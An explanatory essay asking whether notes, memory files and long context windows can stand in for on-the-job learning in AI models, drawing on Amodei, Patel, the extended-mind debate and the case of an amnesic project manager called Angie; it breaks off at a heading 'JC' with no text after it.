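# Does human reliance on notes, checklists and institutions show that AI need not learn on the job?

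## What the argument claims

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. After a company trains and releases a model, customers use it as it is. An accountant or an electrician, by contrast, gets better at the job by doing it, and the improvement lasts. AI researchers call lasting improvement from experience during use "continual learning". Here the term means improvement through changes inside the model, which the models that companies sell today do not have. They rely instead on notes, instructions and records that a model reads when it starts a job and adds to when it stops.

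It is still disputed whether an AI can rely on text instead of learning on the job. Those who think it can often point out that people rely on notebooks, checklists and calendars, and that companies rely on manuals and files, with many still operating long after their founders have left. They argue that if people and companies can manage with documents, a machine that can read a shelf of them in minutes should manage too. Critics answer that people keep learning while they use their notebooks, and that some of the success credited to the notebooks comes from this learning.

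### How a model carries experience from one day to the next

A model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which control how strongly each artificial neuron influences the others. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the output becomes useful. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from early 2026, equates learning with this adjustment. Everything the model knows at release comes from its weights. After release the weights stay fixed, even when a user tells the model that it did well or badly.

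Companies have reasons not to keep training a model while people use it. Training a network on something new tends to overwrite what it could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model that updated itself on every user's feedback would also be open to users who want to corrupt it, according to Transformer. Giving each user separate weights would also cost more, because a company now runs one set for thousands of conversations at once. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), that a single user with a personal set of weights might get a hundredth of the computing efficiency or less. Researchers have built models that alter their own weights. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, comments on one by Jiajun Fan and colleagues, who gave the model a broken version of itself and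 had it repair the known error, a more limited task than learning a job.

With the weights fixed, anything new has to reach the model as text. The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time. It is measured in tokens, which are pieces of words, and large models now take a million or more. Models can improve a good deal by using what is in the window, which is called in-context learning. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described an early example in an interview that Patel published in February 2026 as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Someone gave a model a list of houses with their prices and floor areas, and the model continued the pattern. In effect it did a linear regression, though not very well, on numbers it had never seen and without any change to its weights.

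A model by itself only takes in text and puts out text. The software around it, the harness, gives it tools, files and instructions and runs it in a loop. Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code, its coding product, calls Claude the model and Claude Code the harness. The harness opens files, runs commands, and controls what goes into the model's context window.

Suppose that on Monday a programmer tells Claude that a project's tests fail unless a certain database program is running. The sentence stays in Claude's context window, so Claude starts the database first for the rest of the session. On Tuesday a new session opens with an empty window. Claude's weights haven't changed, so it again runs the tests without the database unless someone wrote the sentence down. Anthropic's documentation on memory describes two kinds of file for such notes. The user writes one, which the company advises should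 contain whatever a new teammate would need to know. Claude writes the other from corrections it has received. At the start of each session, the harness loads the user's file and the first 200 lines, or 25 kilobytes, of an index to Claude's own notes. Claude opens the longer notes when it needs them.

Text can also be lost within a session. When the context window is nearly full, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, which may omit an instruction that the user gave only in conversation. A user can reopen an old session, but the harness does this by reading a stored transcript back into the window, so written records are still the only way anything carries over from one session to the next.

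Notes, retrieval of stored documents and longer context windows are workarounds that let a model use past experience without changing its weights. The dispute is about how far they can replace learning on the job.

### The premises

Pieced together from the writers who defend it, the argument runs like this:

1. People do skilled work with the help of external memory, that is, information they keep outside the brain and consult when they need it.
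2. Firms outlive their staff, because procedures and records carry what the firm knows to whoever comes next.
3. What matters for doing the work is that the right information is available at the right moment. Where it is stored makes no difference.
4. So a model that reads and writes well enough has no need to change its weights.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, makes the broadest version of the argument's claim about humans in *Write Things Down* (September 2026). He ranks the ways humanity has learned. Biological evolution is the slowest and most permanent. Speech, like a context window, is effective but loses information. Writing let learning accumulate and spread. When Claude Code appeared in early 2025, it kept copious notes in Markdown, a plain-text format, and read them back later. Thompson calls this a very crude form of memory that simulated continuous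 learning, although the model itself did not change.

He also gives a smaller example from his own office. He admired David Allen's book *Getting Things Done*, in which Allen advises people to write things down because short-term memory holds so little, but he could never keep up the system. So he hired an assistant to do it, and now has a perfectly organized task list that he does not open himself. The story supports the first premise up to a point, since the external memory worked, but it took another person to run it.

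Amodei comes close to the third premise in his exchange with Patel about programming. Patel suggested that AI had advanced quickly in programming because the code serves as an external memory. Amodei replied that, in that case, a model that reads the code gets from its context window everything a new employee would spend months learning, and he was content to call that learning.

The argument can fail even if its claims about people and firms are true, because people's brains keep changing while they consult their notes. A new employee reads the manual in the first week and is still improving in the sixth month, and nobody can tell by watching how much of that employee's skill came from the manual. Applying the argument to models requires knowing how much documents would help a worker who could not otherwise learn, and ordinary working life rarely shows that.

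The third premise also assumes that what a worker gains from experience is information that could be written down. Some of it is, such as the fact that a client dislikes phone calls. Other parts seem more like procedural skill, which is knowing how to do something through practice, or tacit knowledge, which people use without having written it down and sometimes cannot write down. If much of what a good employee gains is of these kinds, then "the right information" could only ever have been stored in the employee.

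### Enough for what?

People who say that workarounds are enough can mean at least three things. One is that models with fixed weights will bring in enormous sums and change whole industries. Another is that an employer could give AI a whole job, including everything a person would learn in it, and not want the person back. A third is that workarounds are enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition that usually means AI able to do more or less any intellectual work a human can.

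One of these claims can easily be true without the others. A tool that does half the tasks in every office would be worth a lot of money, but it might not be able to do all of any one job. An AI could also do thousands of specific, thoroughly documented jobs and still be helpless in a field where nobody had written anything down. Support for the claim about economic value is therefore little support for the other two, though writers switch between the claims within a paragraph.

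Amodei made all three claims in February 2026. He told Patel that training already gives models far broader knowledge than any person has. Models also learn in context, which he described as like human learning on the job but "a little weaker and a little short term." He said a million tokens can amount to days of human learning. He thought the two together "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, meaning AI at the level of the best human experts, running in great numbers. He added that he did not know for sure and that there might be gaps. He expressed no such doubt that existing methods are enough to produce trillions of dollars of revenue.

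The argument draws on Amodei's comparison of machine and human learning. He describes a scale that runs from evolution through long-term and short-term learning to immediate reaction. He places model training somewhere between evolution and a human lifetime's learning, which he says is why it can take trillions of words, more than any person ever hears. In-context learning falls between a person's long-term and short-term learning. He acknowledges that some human ways of learning therefore have no exact counterpart in a model. The scale does not settle the disputed question of whether a job needs one of those ways of learning.

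The claim about economic value holds up well so far. By Amodei's figures, Anthropic's revenue went from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025, all from models whose weights did not change in use. His forecast of trillions is still at least a hundred times higher, but fixed weights have not yet obviously slowed sales. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Transformer quotes, claims only that models stuck near their current level without continual learning would still have a transformational impact. The same article presents Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI as agreeing with him, but the two agree on little. Lambert goes much further and expects that simply scaling up present systems will produce something indistinguishable from the way humans learn.

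Thompson disagrees with the optimists about what counts as AGI. In early September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Thompson rejected this because he defines AGI as AI that learns continuously, and neither Astra nor Claude updates its weights over time. By that definition, workarounds cannot produce AGI, however capable they become. Thompson concedes that this may not matter in practice, given what writing has already done for humanity.

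His evidence comes from planning a home server in August. Claude kept making wrong assumptions about the price of memory chips, which had risen steeply since its training data ended in January, and kept urging him to wait for prices to fall. Looking up the current price is something a workaround does well. The expectation that prices would soon fall is harder to fix with a note, because it is a habit of judgment the model learned in training. One anecdote is weak evidence, but it shows the sort of error to look for, in which the model has the new fact in its context but still reasons with its old weights.

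### Fifty days of notes

The most detailed case for notes is *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a post from early 2026 on the forum LessWrong. Its author assumes that nobody finds a good way to update a model's weights during use, and proposes a way for the model to behave as if it were learning on the job. When the model finishes a task, it writes a handful of short memories that stay in the context window permanently, such as a note that a company likes its correspondence in German. It also saves full documentation of what it did and found out to a disk, where later models can search it.

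Permanent memories use up space, so the author works out how long the space would last. Take a window of a million tokens and reserve half of it for the task in hand. That leaves 500,000 tokens for memories. Let the model do ten tasks a day, each adding 1,000 tokens of new memories, which makes 10,000 a day. Then

(1,000,000 − 500,000) ÷ 10,000 = 50 days

before the memories fill their half of the window. If the model could get by on 1,000 new tokens a day in all, the same sum gives 500 days. The author made these numbers up, and says so; they are there to show how much room there is. The post treats 10,000 tokens a day as close to a worst case, since most memories could be pointers to the documentation, and few people memorize several thousand words of new material every day of their lives.

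In the author's scenario, the company releases a better model after fifty days. The new model takes over the old notes and rewrites them more concisely, which gains perhaps another fifty days, and the cycle repeats. The author argues that if the interval between releases shrank to a day or an hour, the result would be functionally the same as continual learning.

The calculation answers the worry about capacity fairly well, but not whether a model can make good use of half a million tokens of notes. Current practice is much more cautious than the post. Claude Code loads 25 kilobytes of index at the start of a session, which is about 6,000 tokens at four characters per token. At the post's rate, a model would fill that before the end of its first day. Anthropic also advises users to keep each instruction file under 200 lines because Claude follows longer files less reliably. So today, attention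 to the notes seems to become the limit well before the window is full. Patel raised a similar point with Amodei, that people report worse performance when the context gets very long. Amodei answered that this can happen when a company trains a model on shorter texts than it later serves, and that it is an engineering problem.

According to the LessWrong post, notes do not work well yet because models are not good enough at writing them. To write a useful note, a model has to separate what it just learned from what it already knew, guess what a fresh copy of itself will not know, and state the difference briefly. The post proposes training this skill directly. A model would write notes after a task, and a new copy would use them to attempt the same task, similar tasks and unrelated ones. Training would reward the pair for their combined results, minus a penalty for the length of the notes.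 The unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore its notes. The proposal is a sketch that the author had not tested.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* narrows its conclusion considerably by conceding that notes supply only information, and that greater general capability has to wait for the next release. One commenter objects that companies do not train the next model on what happened in a particular user's office, so the new release is better in general but still knows that office only from the notes. If the office requires a skill that nobody can write down, waiting fifty days for a better model does not supply it, unless the model happens to have learned the skill elsewhere. The author replies that a model can learn a made-up game from its rules and a few examples, and that if it writes down its mistakes and the reasons for them, a fresh copy that reads those notes will play better.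 The commenter answers that models can learn the rules of chess this way but cannot reach the level of the best human players. Another commenter contrasts notes with consolidated long-term memory, and the author suggests in reply that a large enough working memory might make consolidation unnecessary.

### The editor after six months

Patel disagrees with most of this, citing the video editors he employs for his podcast. Over many months they learn what the audience likes, what he likes, and which compromises he will accept. He wants to know when an AI will have the ability that an editor has after six months on the job.

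In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) he reported spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to do much smaller chores, such as tidying transcripts and picking clips to post. He rated the models five out of ten, but their failure to improve bothered him more than the score. A human editor who does middling work can learn from the employer's comments and do better next time. With a model he could only rework the instructions, and in his experience that produced nothing like a person's improvement. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by handing each new pupil the last pupil's notes. Models did adapt within a session. If he rewrote a few bad paragraphs of a joint essay himself, the model's suggestions for the next ones became good, but this adaptation was lost when the session ended. He doubted that a written summary could preserve it, except in software, where so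 much of the work is already text.

When Patel put the case of the editor to Amodei, Amodei answered that the AI would go through the old interviews, the history of edits and the reactions on social media, would question Patel and his staff, "and from that, do the job." He said that this depended on several things, and that one obstacle was using a computer screen reliably. He recalled that scores on a standard test of this skill had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in a year and a quarter. Patel was not persuaded. He said that even if that were solved, he would have no ongoing way to help the system get better at his work. He now rated the models at perhaps seven out of ten on choosing clips. If one man's offhand ratings mean anything, the models had improved at his chores in eight months because companies released new ones, but his complaint was the same.

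Amodei's list applies the third premise to a real job. It would work to the extent that an editor's taste can be recovered from past edits and good questions. An edit history shows that the editor cut a pause at minute forty. It may not show why the editor kept a similar pause at minute fifty, and the editor might not be able to explain it either. It is hard to know how much of the job involves choices like this without measuring it, and neither man offered a measurement.

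In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a human in any white-collar work, such as his video editor's. He thought that if AI progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear, so he also doubted some of the larger economic claims. An *AI 2027* forecaster, replying under the essay, put the even-odds date at the end of 2028, because AI would by then be speeding up AI research itself. In February 2026, Amodei guessed that an AI editor Patel would like as well as the human was one to two years away, "maybe one to three." He called that a fifty-fifty hunch, and put the chance within ten years at 95% to 99%. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel still held that AIs cannot do whole jobs as competently as people if all they can do is write Markdown files from one session to the next.

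Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also replied to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, thought Patel's diagnosis was partly wrong. He argued that AI fails at most useful tasks for other reasons, such as plain confusion, and that some simple extra training would probably be enough for the podcast chores. His argument counts against Patel's pessimism, but it doesn't support the case for notes, because extra training changes the model's weights.

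The forecasts have the same difficulty. Patel's even-odds date is for AI that can do every kind of white-collar work and learn as smoothly as a person, while Amodei was talking about AI that could do one editor's job, by whatever means. He also told Patel that Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two. An AI editor that arrives in 2028 may therefore have weights that change as it works. If so, Amodei will have been right about the date, but the argument from notebooks will remain untested.

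## Otto's notebook and the extended mind

The argument for notes assumes that it doesn't matter where a worker keeps information, as long as it is available when needed. Philosophers have disagreed about a similar claim for almost thirty years. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) claimed that a person's mind can include objects outside the body, and their main example was a man with a notebook. Researchers who build memory for AI agents now cite this example, though Clark and Chalmers were asking what a belief is, not how anyone learns a job.

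### Inga and Otto

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere. He writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. When he hears about the same exhibition, he finds the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street too.

Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, since people aren't usually thinking about most of what they believe. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook. The entry is there when he needs it, and the entry and his wish to see the exhibition explain where he walks, just as Inga's memory and the same wish explain where she walks. They also imagine a Twin Otto, whose body and brain are identical to Otto's but who once wrote down 51st Street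 by mistake and so walks there. Since only the notebooks differ, they conclude that the two men's beliefs differ because of something outside their heads.

The usual reply is that Otto at first believes only that the address is in his notebook, and comes to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street when he reads it. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later defense of the theory, Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step". One could also say that Inga first believes that her memory holds the address and then consults it. Nobody describes her that way, because the extra step explains nothing. Clark thinks it explains nothing about Otto either, because he is so used to the notebook that he opens it without thinking.

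The example rests on a rule that Clark later named the parity principle. It holds that if a process in the world helps a person with a task, and people would call it part of thinking without hesitation if it happened inside a head, then it is part of that person's thinking. Clark and Chalmers illustrate this with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had calculated that turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often pressed the button to find out whether a shape would fit, not just to position it. If a brain implant did the turning, it would seem natural to call that thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently because it is outside the skull.

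They do not let in every notebook. Otto's has four features that make his case a clear one:

1. Constancy: it is always part of his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it where it would be relevant.
2. Easy access: he can get at the information without difficulty.
3. Trust: he automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. Past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some point, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

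Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether belief requires past endorsement, because people may pick up ordinary beliefs without noticing. The other features come in degrees, so someone who often answers "I don't know" without looking in a diary has a weaker claim to believe what is in it. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark rules out a book on a shelf at home. He also rules out Google on a phone, because people don't trust search results the way they trust their memories.

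### Attached to a mind or part of one

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy". They say he infers from an object's close and reliable connection to a thinker that the object is part of the thinker's mind. They mock the theory with a joke about a pencil that thinks two and two make four because a mathematician is using it. Nerve cells have a close and reliable connection to the muscles they control, but they are not part of those muscles. To know whether an object takes part in thinking, one has to look at what goes on inside it.

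Adams and Aizawa propose that thinking must involve states that have meaning in their own right. The ink in Otto's notebook has meaning only because readers of English share a convention, whereas Inga's brain states have meaning without anyone agreeing on it. Clark had answered an earlier version of this proposal by arguing that a person can solve a problem by imagining the overlapping circles of a Venn diagram, whose meaning is a matter of convention, and that this is surely thinking. He also imagined Martians who store pictures of printed words in their brains and read them later, and he expected everyone to count the pictures as Martian memory. Adams and Aizawa reply that the convention covers circles on paper, and that a mental image of the circles may get its meaning in some other way. They admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process thinking.

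Michael Wheeler, a philosopher on Clark's side, makes a more useful concession in *In Defense of Extended Functionalism* (2010). He agrees that a causal connection is not enough to make an object part of someone's mind, even if the person could not have done the task without it. He adds the premise of functionalism, the view that something is a memory or a belief because of the job it does in the whole system, whatever it is made of. If the notebook does the same job as a memory, then it is one. The pencil joke is not an objection to this version of the argument, but it remains an open question whether a notebook does the same job.

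### How much like memory a notebook has to be

In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), Robert Rupert argued that Otto's notebook does not work like human memory, citing experiments on how people remember. In one, Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower had people learn pairs of words such as "cow" and "ball". Some read a sentence that linked the two words, and others made up their own. The second group did significantly better when they later had to supply the missing word, which psychologists call the generation effect. Rupert then imagined the same test with open notebooks, where everyone would look up the answer and it would make no difference who had thought of the sentence.

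Rupert's other main example is negative transfer. People learn a list of married couples by name. The experimenter then tells them that all the couples have divorced and remarried, and asks them to learn the new pairs. They learn these more slowly than the original list because the old pairs interfere. Someone with a notepad avoids this problem by writing down the new list and putting the old one aside. Rupert also points out that long conversations depend on a fast internal memory of what both people have said, and that nobody could hold a long conversation while leafing through a written record of it.

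Rupert concludes that notebooks and memories are different kinds of thing, and that a science of memory gains nothing by treating them as one. He prefers a more modest theory, "embedded cognition", which says that people's thinking depends very heavily on external tools but that these tools are not part of the mind. He also sees a dilemma in the condition that Otto must have consciously endorsed the information in the past. If the condition is dropped, Otto counts as believing all the numbers in a telephone directory. If it is kept, a notebook entry counts as a belief only because of a conscious act in Otto's brain, so the brain keeps the special status that Clark and Chalmers wanted to take away.

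Wheeler replies by imagining a person whose brain stores and retrieves the right information at the right time but never shows the generation effect. Psychologists would want to study this person, he says, but none would decide that the person had no memory. He concludes that the effect is not essential to memory, so a notebook does not need it either. Wheeler credits Mark Rowlands with the worry that this debate could reach a stalemate, because a detailed comparison will always find a difference and a coarse one will always find a match. Wheeler thinks his example resolves this, since psychologists already use "memory" in the broad sense when they study unusual cases. Rupert had already argued that such a broad sense would explain very little.

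Wheeler seems to be right about the word "memory", but Rupert's findings matter more to the question about AI than to the dispute he meant them for. The generation effect is a fact about learning, in which working on the material changes the person who works on it. Negative transfer happens when old learning interferes with new learning in the same store. A notebook avoids this interference, which gives notes a real advantage over retraining and its catastrophic forgetting. But composing a good sentence changes the notebook only by adding that sentence, and it makes no lasting change to the writer if the writer is a model with fixed weights.

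### The conditions applied to a memory file

Yusuf Khan and Carlo Lipizzi have applied the Otto conditions to AI agents. Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, treat easy access mainly as a matter of speed. An agent works in steps, and each step takes perhaps a second. Let *r* be the length of a step, *c* the time one lookup takes, and *β* the largest share of total time that memory may use up. The number of lookups an agent can afford per step is then

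*f* = *β* ÷ (1 − *β*) × *r* ÷ *c*

With *β* at a tenth and *r* at one second, a store that runs inside the agent's program takes about 0.117 milliseconds per lookup, which allows about 950 lookups per step. A store across a network takes 312 milliseconds per lookup, which allows 0.36 lookups per step, or about one every three steps. In a trial with two models and a fixed time allowance for memory, agents repeated none of 12 actions when the store was fast, and 7.2 on average when a delay of 110 milliseconds left no time for any lookup. The experimenters chose the allowance, so the trial mostly shows what happens when an agent has no time to check its memory.

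An agent usually has better access to its notes than Otto, who needs several seconds to find a page. Claude Code loads some notes at the start of a session, so Claude doesn't have to look them up, and it can retrieve the rest in a few moments. So if Otto's notebook meets the standard for access, an agent's memory file does too.

The harness can make notes available by loading the file, but constancy also requires the agent to consult them when they matter. Khan and Lipizzi gave four models a six-turn task about a trip, with a context window too small to hold the whole conversation. Without a memory store, the models recalled none of the five facts they needed. With one, they recalled between 3.6 and 4.8 on average. They saved as many as 17 items but read from the store only once per run, retrieving eight items. Every fact they missed was in the store. When Khan and Lipizzi added ordinary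 code that checked for duplicates before each save, copies no longer took up places among the eight items, and the averages rose to between 4.8 and 5. Telling the models to restate the facts in every reply also led them to recall all five, but the amount of text this requires grows with the number of facts and turns.

The models in this trial wrote notes diligently but were poor at looking things up. Otto does not have this problem because he already has the habit of opening his notebook. An agent must either acquire that habit in training or rely on the harness to do the checking.

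A memory file does worst on trust. A model's output depends on its weights as well as the note, and the weights sometimes override the note. *Position* (2025), a paper on how language model agents differ from ordinary agents, points out that a model's next output may differ greatly from a detailed stored record of past dealings. *The Library Theorem* (2026), by Mainen, says that files extend what a model can do only if the model treats them as the authority. A model relies on its weights alone if it skips the file because it "already knows" the answer. Ben Thompson's trouble with Claude, which kept predicting that memory-chip prices would fall, looks like a mild case of this.

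Software can make an agent rely on its notes in simple cases. In one of Khan and Lipizzi's designs, the program around the model checks the record before every action and blocks anything the agent has already done, regardless of the model's output. It is hard to see how a program could do this for a note such as "the client likes a light touch", because the model has to interpret the note before anyone can tell whether it complied.

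It is also unclear whether an agent should trust its notes as Otto does. Twin Otto walks to the wrong street because he trusts his notebook, and he will do so again tomorrow unless he works out what went wrong and corrects the entry. An agent that writes down a false conclusion will likewise keep acting on it unless it finds and corrects the error. Its user would probably want it to doubt its notes a little, but then it would not meet Clark and Chalmers's condition that notes be trusted automatically.

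The condition of past endorsement is hard to apply. Claude's own notes come from an earlier session, which used the same weights unless the company has since released a new model, and nobody knows whether anything in that session amounted to conscious acceptance. The model had no part in writing the user's file, as if Otto's sister had filled in some of his pages. But Clark and Chalmers were ready to give up this condition, so failing it does little to weaken the case for counting the memory file as part of an extended mind.

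### AI in a person's mind, and notes in an AI's

Much of what philosophers have written about generative AI and extended minds since 2023 concerns people who think with the help of AI. Clark returned to the subject in *Nature Communications* in 2025. According to *The Library Theorem*, he extends the original thesis to generative AI and argues that language models are candidates for the kind of coupling Otto has with his notebook. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coined the word "midtended" for creative work that a person and a generative AI produce together, because it falls between work the person directs from within and work that outside resources extend. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) treats so-called AI psychosis as a delusion spread across a person and a chatbot. It also describes a second wave of extended-mind theory,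 whose supporters hold that a tool can be part of the mind by adding something the brain lacks, and no longer require it to match what the brain does.

Each of these cases centers on a human whose brain keeps learning. A lawyer who has used a chatbot for a year may be a much better lawyer with it than without it, and the pair may even deserve to count as one mind, but all of the year's improvement could be in the lawyer. The example therefore doesn't show whether the chatbot could have improved by keeping notes on the lawyer.

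Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, ask whether a model with an external store of text is itself an extended system. To find out, they built Digital Andy, which combines an old OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 58 of Clark's publications, almost a million words, cut into sections and paragraphs. When someone asks a question, the software finds the five sections or twenty paragraphs closest to it in meaning and gives them to the model with the question. The model's weights don't change. Other researchers had earlier imitated the philosopher Daniel Dennett by training a model further on his writings, which does change the weights.

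Digital Andy, a model that reads from a store of text, can answer questions about the extended mind, and that ability plainly depends on the store. Even so, Smart and colleagues, who include Andy Clark, one of the two originators of the extended mind, decide that it does not qualify as an extended AI system, at least in this simple form. Mainen is more generous and holds that a model with an indexed set of files is a different cognitive system from the model alone. Either way, Digital Andy's answers are just as useful to a student who wants to know what Clark thinks about notebooks.

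### What Otto brings to the notebook

Otto can use his notebook because he has knowledge and skills that are not written in it. He can read, he knows what a museum is, he can find his way around New York, and he remembers that he has a notebook and should look in it. Clark and Chalmers reasonably take all this for granted, because they only want to show that a stored fact can count as a belief. A thought experiment cannot show how many of these abilities a real person with severe amnesia keeps.

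The argument about AI needs a stronger conclusion, that stored text can supply competence. Suppose the museum trains both Inga and Otto to clean old varnish from paintings. After six months, Inga can tell from the drag of the swab when to stop, while Otto has careful notes on how to use the swab. By the parity principle, he may well believe everything in his notes, but he may still ruin a painting. The principle would count the notes as Inga's skill only if they would be that skill inside his head, and memorizing them would not enable him to feel when to stop.

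If Otto had cleaned paintings for thirty years before he fell ill, a page of notes on each picture might be all he needed in the new job. This is roughly how Dario Amodei sees AI models. In his view, training has already taught them the profession, and the context window only has to supply the particulars. He may be right about many jobs, but that depends on how much of each job the training covered, and we can't learn that from Otto using his notebook to find the museum.

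The extended-mind literature gives the brain a larger role than the argument for notes does. Clark and Chalmers write that children and trainees grow up using tools such as language and computers, and that the brain "learns to play its role" alongside them. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's later statement, "Cognition is organism centered even when it is not organism bound." On this account, people become good with their notebooks partly because their brains adapt to them. Training can make a model good at using notes in general, but after release it can adapt to a particular set of notes only by rereading them or writing more.

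Reading notes does make the work easier. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the field, describes a memory store as turning an agent's recall into recognition. The agent no longer has to produce a fact unaided, but it still has to find the right entry and see that it applies. Seeing that an old note applies to a new case is itself a skill, and sometimes it is most of the skill a task requires. Wheeler, who argued for a coarse comparison of memories with notebooks, allows that it may fail here, because flexible generalization may depend on the fine-grained organization of a network of simple units. He adds that such a network could be outside the skull, for example running on a mobile device. So even on his view, the object that could take over this part of thinking is another network rather than a page of text.

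A person can therefore accept the extended mind and reject the argument for notes. They might agree that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, and that an agent and its files form a single mind, but deny that adding beliefs to that mind will make it a good video editor. It is just as consistent to reject the extended mind and accept the argument for notes. Rupert thinks that tools are not part of the mind, but that human thinking depends on them very heavily. Someone who agrees with him could expect an agent with good notes to do an accountant's whole job. They would not care whether the notes were part of the agent, just as an employer does not care whether a spreadsheet is part of the accountant.

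The thought experiment does support the premise about storage for plain facts. If a worker reliably reads and believes a written note of a street address, or of the fact that a project's tests need a certain database running, the note is about as good as a memory. In Clark and Chalmers's example, Otto looks up a fact of this kind for an errand he already has all the skills to do.

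## Two people with amnesia who lived and worked by notes

People with anterograde amnesia cannot form new lasting memories of facts and events, and some of them rely on notes to run their lives. Those who do are the closest real-life equivalent to Otto and his notebook. AI researchers began comparing language models to people with this condition soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *Memento and Large Language Models* (January 2023), Boaz Barak likened the model behind ChatGPT to the hero of the film *Memento*. The hero remembers his life up to a violent attack but nothing since, and relies on notes, Polaroid photographs and tattoos. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the same comparison in 2025.

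The model Barak used could handle 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 words, including both the question and the answer. He asked it for a poem about the 2022 World Cup final, which took place after its training data ended, and the poem named neither team. He then had it summarize the Wikipedia article on the match, and he repeated his request with the summary placed before it. The new poem named the right finalists and the right winner, and it mentioned Kylian Mbappé's three goals.

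Barak also gives a theoretical reason to think that notes could be enough. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, follows a fixed set of rules and looks at one symbol at a time, but it can write on a tape and read the tape back later. With enough tape, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. So in principle, a task of any length can be split into short pieces joined by notes. But this requires the machine to have the right program, and nobody has written one that can do the job of Dwarkesh Patel's video editor.

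A person who knew a great deal but could learn nothing new might be able to do simple office work from written instructions. But even a data-entry clerk soon learns, for example, that one supplier always puts the date in the wrong box. An employer could add each such oddity to the instructions, but would probably tire of this before covering them all. Hardly anyone has amnesia that severe with the rest of the mind intact, but a few people have come close, and one of them managed projects for a living.

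### Angie

In 1985, a woman researchers call Angie (a pseudonym) was 29, taught special education and was working on a doctorate. A flu shot sent her into anaphylactic shock while she was driving, and she hit a telephone pole. The crash badly damaged her medial temporal lobes, which contain the hippocampus, a part of the brain people need to form new memories of events. She had no access to treatment and eventually lost her friends, fiancé and job.

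*Successful life outcome and management of real-world memory demands* (Duff, Wszalek and colleagues, 2008) describes her at age 50. Her IQ was 126 and her general memory index was 49. Both scales have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so her IQ was in about the top 4%, while fewer than one person in a thousand has a memory score as low as hers.

Neal Cohen, who worked on that paper, told her life story to the journalist Michael Lemonick. Lemonick writes in *Forgotten, but Not Gone* that she moved to a new town, went back to graduate school, married, and helped raise her husband's three children. She also became a project manager at an educational testing company. When people asked what she did, she answered, "I manage projects," but she could not name a project, explain what the job involved, or say what her salary was.

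She had notes all over the house. At work she wrote down her thoughts at length and kept color-coded folders and a heavily annotated calendar, with several layers of duplication. In staff meetings she had her subordinates report on their projects in turn, took notes while they talked, and then repeated what each had told her. She did this to make up for her memory loss, but her staff thought it was an open leadership style that showed she valued their ideas.

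This is the best human evidence for the argument for notes. Almost everything particular to the job was on paper, and by Cohen's account she did the job successfully, though he offered Lemonick no comparison with other managers. But her earlier knowledge also matters. She had taught and begun doctoral work before the crash, and her employer made educational tests, so she presumably understood much of the business already. Such knowledge tends to survive a brain injury. In *Memory Problems and Returning to Work After TBI*, a podcast from the Model Systems Knowledge Translation Center, Angelle Sander explains that someone with 15 years in a job will probably still remember its procedures, but will have trouble when they change and may have trouble applying a policy to a new situation.

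The job suited her too. Her subordinates had ordinary memories and presumably knew how each project stood and why. Angie had to collect what they knew and keep it in order. It is unclear whether she could have done one of their jobs as well as her own.

With relentless practice, Angie learned to drive from home to the supermarket and back, and from home to the children's schools. But she could not combine these routes to drive from the supermarket to a school, and if she met a detour on a familiar route, she had to turn round and go home. A language model with both routes in its context window could easily work out how to join them, since the answer follows from the text. But it could not do as Angie did and repeat a route until it no longer had to relearn it each morning.

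She may have learned something about people in the same way. She told the researchers that she had to watch out for one colleague because "she'll stab you in the back," but she could not explain how she had come to feel that. She may have read it in her own notes, or her brain may have kept the distrust after losing the memory of what caused it. In the second case, her folders were not the only way she retained experience from her job.

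Angie eventually took early retirement and stopped taking part in research. She had found it exhausting to seem normal. Duff and Kurczek (2011), in *Effects of hippocampal amnesia on discourse following traumatic brain injury*, single out her ability to hide the amnesia in everyday settings, and she was determined to keep her colleagues from finding out how bad it was. An AI agent does not need to hide its memory limits and does not get tired, so her retirement is weak evidence about how long an agent could keep working from notes.

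### JC

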